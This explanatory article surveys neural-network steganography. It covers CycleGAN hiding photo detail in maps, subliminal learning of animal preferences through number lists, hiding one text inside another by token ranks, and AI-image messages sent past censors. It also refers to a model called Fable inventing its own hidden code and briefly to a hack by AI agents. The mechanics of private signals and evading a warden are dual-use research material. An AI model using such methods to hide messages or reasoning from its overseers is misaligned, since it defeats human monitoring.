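Urquhart decided to hide his prayer and also designed the cipher. In the October study, the researchers decided that there would be a hidden message, and Fable designed the code. Experiments with other neural networks divide these two jobs differently, and in some of them nobody decided to hide anything.

### A photograph inside a map

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a code that arose from training alone. The researchers trained CycleGAN, a system that converts pictures of one kind into another, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps.

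The system has one network that turns photographs into maps and another that turns maps into photographs. Training rewards a map for looking like a real one, which a further network judges. It also rewards the pair for a successful round trip. If x is a photograph, F(x) is the map made from it and G(F(x)) is the photograph rebuilt from that map, then training tries to make this difference as small as possible:

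‖G(F(x)) − x‖

The two goals conflict because a map leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Roofs with and without black dots become the same grey shape. The map looks wrong if the map-making network draws the dots, but the photo-making network can't restore them if they are left out. Training therefore rewards the map-making network for recording the dots in marks too faint to spoil the map.

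In a simple version of such a code, the map-making network would give the roof a brightness of 200 on a scale of 0 to 255, but use 201 wherever the photograph has a dot. Nobody would see the difference, and the photo-making network could learn to draw a dot at every 201.

Chu and colleagues noticed the effect on a white roof patterned with black dots. The roof was solid grey in the map, yet the dots came back in the rebuilt photograph. The photograph wasn't in CycleGAN's training data, so the network couldn't have memorized the dots. When the researchers strongly increased the local contrast of a generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty. A real map didn't have this pattern.

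They then added random noise to the map. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the rebuilt photograph nearly as much as far stronger noise did. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did little harm, so the hidden detail must be mostly in tiny differences between nearby pixels. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards such differences to make files smaller, also destroyed the reconstruction. Fable's stars would survive JPEG compression much better.

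CycleGAN's real code is less tidy than the example with 200 and 201. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a photograph of a grass field, in two places, and recorded how each tree changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. But each change spread far beyond its tree, and adding one to a different map didn't always produce a tree.

In terms of the prisoners' problem, the map-making network is Alice, the photo-making network is Bob, and the network that judges the maps is the warden. Alice and Bob train together, so they have plenty of time to settle on a code. Chu and colleagues found evidence that both sides adapt. They could make the photo-making network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal they needed became weaker as training went on, because the photo-making network was becoming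 more sensitive.

An attacker could use the same trick to control the network's output. And when a network can hide details in the map, training puts less pressure on it to learn what the map's visible shapes mean.

Later attempts to stop networks from hiding information had mixed results. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes a similar system for altering faces. Flipping the pictures, changing their colours or moving them around during training didn't stop the network from hiding information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the resulting faces lacked fine detail. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) reports more success with microscope images of cell nuclei. Filtering out the finest detail in the generated images removed the hidden signal and made the images more useful for training another program to outline nuclei.

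The CycleGAN result shows that a hidden signal in a model's output can be elaborate, with a sender and a reader closely fitted to each other, even when nobody intended to hide anything.

### Number lists that pass on a favourite animal

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. One language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers. The teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and 298.

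The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls. After training, it often names the owl as its favourite animal and may bring owls into answers to everyday questions.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. When training could change all the student's weights freely, the student named the cat 3 percent of the time. When they restricted the changes as tightly as their method allowed, it named the cat 87 percent of the time. They adjusted the learning speed separately for each kind of student and reported the setting with the strongest effect, so 87 percent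 is closer to a best case than an average.

A student with less freedom to change picks up more of the preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because restrictions favour simple solutions. A general preference for cats may be a simpler way to imitate the teacher's numbers than thousands of small adjustments, one for each pattern in the lists.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had instead concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, the method of restricted training that both teams used. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at a middle level of restriction and vanished without any. When Feng and colleagues tuned the speed of learning at every level, they found a steady decline. They also produced the effect without tight LoRA restrictions, by penalising large changes to the weights or by supplying much more data.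 This is good evidence that the effect is not purely a by-product of LoRA.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect is fragile. They told one student in an opening instruction that it was ChatGPT, and trained it to continue sequences of numbers. When they asked for its favourite animal under the same instruction, 97.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. When they told it instead that it was Qwen, its real name, the figure was 0.9 percent.

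#### What the numbers carry

Much of the effect comes from how often the teacher uses each number, and no single list contains the word "owl" in code. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a test with small open models called Pythia. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and the new lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect. Replacing the stars' heights with random draws from the heights already in the picture would destroy the hidden sentence.

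In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a student model can pick up another model's preference for an animal by learning from the numbers it chooses. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. An instruction to love cats shifts these internal numbers in a fairly consistent direction, which makes the model more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks when it continues a list. A student that learns to pick the same numbers tends to learn the same internal shift, and therefore the same preference for cats.

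They tested this by removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote its lists, but keeping the instruction about the animal. Students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference. They also added the shift to a model without the instruction, and students trained on its lists did acquire the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. The shift is therefore a large part of the cause, though perhaps not all of it.

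This also explains why the effect depends on a shared base model. The link between cats and certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so another model has different links. Blank and colleagues checked this with two open models, Qwen and OLMo. Adding OLMo's own shift for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, got a similar effect without a teacher. They trained models on random numbers but left out those they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal, such as the elephant. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even when the models had the same training recipe and only the random start was different. Their note is preliminary, but it fits the idea of accidental links.

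Feng and colleagues did find some weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss a related effect called phantom transfer. For example, a teacher model that prefers the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference. The remaining answers can still pass the preference on to a different model. With phantom transfer, people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the answers closely, so the filtered text probably still contains ordinary clues.

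*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that subliminal learning also occurs in models that take in pictures. In the paper, a preference passed from teacher to student through an unrelated task involving images and numbers.

A shared base model works a little like a shared key, because the same lists strongly affect a student that has the teacher's base model and have little or no effect on one that doesn't. But the student has to train on thousands of lists, and it picks up only a vague preference. The Fable session that read the star picture recovered a particular sentence without any training on the picture. Subliminal learning therefore makes it more plausible that copies of a model could have private signals, but it isn't evidence that Fable's pictures contain any.

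### One text inside another

People can also design the code themselves and use a neural network as one part of it. Norelli and Bronstein do this in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), using the list of likely next words that a language model calculates at every step. They call the method Calgacus in the version they published in 2026.

Suppose Alice wants to hide "Meet at noon". She first runs a language model on her message and notes how highly the model ranked each word before she wrote it. If "Meet" is the third most likely opening word, its rank is 3. She then gives the model a secret prompt, such as "A postcard from the lake:", and has it write a new text. At each step, she takes the word with the rank she noted. The word lists in this example are invented:

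| Likeliest words in the message | Message word | Rank | Likeliest words in the postcard | Postcard word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, The, Meet | Meet | 3 | The, A, Cold | Cold |
| me, at, us | at | 2 | and, water, nights | water |
| noon, the, six | noon | 1 | sparkles, is, runs | sparkles |

Alice sends "Cold water sparkles". Bob has the same model and knows the secret prompt, so he can work out that these words were the model's third, second and first choices. He then runs the model without the prompt, takes its third, second and first choices, and gets "Meet at noon".

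Someone who uses the wrong prompt gets the wrong ranks. After "A recipe for soup:", for example, "Cold" might be the fiftieth most likely word. They would then decode the first word of the message as the fiftieth most likely opening word, which could be any word.

Real language models rank about 100,000 tokens instead of whole words, but the procedure is the same. Norelli and Bronstein hid a paragraph attacking Julius Caesar in a recipe for roast boar and also in a speech praising him. The cover has exactly as many tokens as the message. A laptop with a graphics card took about five seconds to hide the paragraph and about the same to recover it.

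The method works because a good model predicts ordinary writing well. Most ranks are then low, so the cover consists mostly of likely words. A string of random letters and digits has high ranks, so the cover was nonsense when Norelli and Bronstein hid one. Hiding a poem in Romanesco, the dialect of Rome, also gave a garbled result, as did using GPT-2, which is too weak. Alice's and Bob's computers must also calculate the same ranks, but they may not if their graphics chips round numbers differently.

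To test how natural the covers look, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts, cut each to 85 tokens and had a model calculate how probable each was. They then hid each of three posts in 100 different covers. The covers' probabilities all fell within the range of the real posts, but on average the covers were less probable than the posts they concealed.

This is because some words are almost certain. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", a good model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 percent. The method writes "Caesar" only if the next rank is 1, as it was for about 40 percent of the tokens in one magazine article. If a cover has five such places, and the ranks are independent, the method writes the expected word in all five about 1 percent of the time. A model writing normally would do so at least 77 percent of the time. A warden with a language model could look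 for these odd choices, which the perfectly secure methods would avoid.

Without the prompt, the warden would still have trouble reading the message. Norelli and Bronstein point out that the warden might guess a natural-sounding prompt from the cover, and that adding a random string to the prompt would prevent this. Some wrong prompts could produce a plausible but false message, which Alice could offer if the warden forced her to reveal her key.

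Leichter (2026) argued on a cryptography mailing list, in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, that the method could equally well be called encryption. Like a cipher, it uses a key to turn one text into another, but the result also passes for ordinary writing.

The language model plays a much smaller part here than Fable did in the October study, where Fable had access to the message and had to invent a way to draw it. Here, the model ranks words for the postcard without access to the words "Meet at noon", and a simple program makes every choice. Project CETI's *When Text Hides Text* (2026), a statement from the whale research group where Norelli and Bronstein work, describes the model as a conduit that has no access to the hidden message.

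### Messages for people behind a censor

*Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026) uses AI-generated pictures to get messages past internet censorship. The sender posts a picture in an online community where people share AI art, and the receiver downloads it like any other visitor. A censor who couldn't tell which pictures carry messages would have to block the whole community to stop them.

Assemblage hides the message with an existing method called Pulsar. Pulsar works with a type of image generator that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, adding a little new randomness along the way. It uses the message and a shared key to determine some of that added randomness. The finished picture looks like any other from the same generator, and Pulsar comes with a proof that a censor without the key can't tell the difference.

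The receiver can find the sender's picture without trying to decode every picture in the community. With the key, the receiver's computer can work out in advance roughly what the sender's picture will look like, because the message changes only small details. It then compares new posts with this prediction. Checking a day's posts in one Reddit community, about 150 pictures, would take less than a second.

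Jois and colleagues tested image generators for churches, faces, bedrooms and cats. Church images held 618 bytes on average, and cat images held 369. Fable's forty stars hold at most 24 bytes, so the average church image holds about 26 times as much.

For a longer message, Assemblage spreads the text over several pictures and adds spare pictures. Three hundred random English words took six pictures of churches, any four of which are almost always enough to recover the text. A laptop could prepare and encode the church pictures in less than 90 seconds and decode the message in less than 30. The same words took twenty pictures of cats, partly because the amount each cat picture could hold varied so much.

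The messages got through on six of the eight platforms that Jois and colleagues tried: DeviantArt, Discord, Imgur, Reddit, Telegram and X. They failed on WeChat and Rednote, which compress pictures too heavily. The researchers describe those two platforms as known for censorship, so the system failed where people may need it most. On Discord, the receiver had to use the platform's own download button, because the copy that the browser saved was smaller and had lost the message.

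This test measures whether a message arrives but doesn't measure whether a censor would notice it. The proof covers only the picture, while a censor can also look at the account and the caption. A new account that suddenly posts twenty cat pictures could attract attention. Jois and colleagues had ChatGPT write the captions, which sounded unnaturally polished unless the prompt included examples and asked for something short and simple.

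Sender and receiver must also share a key beforehand. Jois and colleagues suggest that a journalist could bring one when travelling to a more repressive country. Fable's pictures need no key, so a censor could read them too.

### Where Fable's pictures belong

The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents, which Dellinger connects with the October study, shows why people worry that a model could also hide something without being asked.

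People requested the hidden message in Fable's pictures and supplied its words, as they did for the postcard and the churches. But Norelli and Bronstein designed their code, as did the inventors of Pulsar, whereas Fable came up with its own. A person can learn the rule for reading Fable's code in a minute. CycleGAN's code had no human designer either, but it developed over a long period of training, and Chu and colleagues described its general properties but gave no rule for reading it.

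An investigator couldn't tell from the star picture alone whether someone had asked the model to hide a message, because a model could hide the same sentence in the same forty stars without being asked. The investigator would also need to see the model's instructions.
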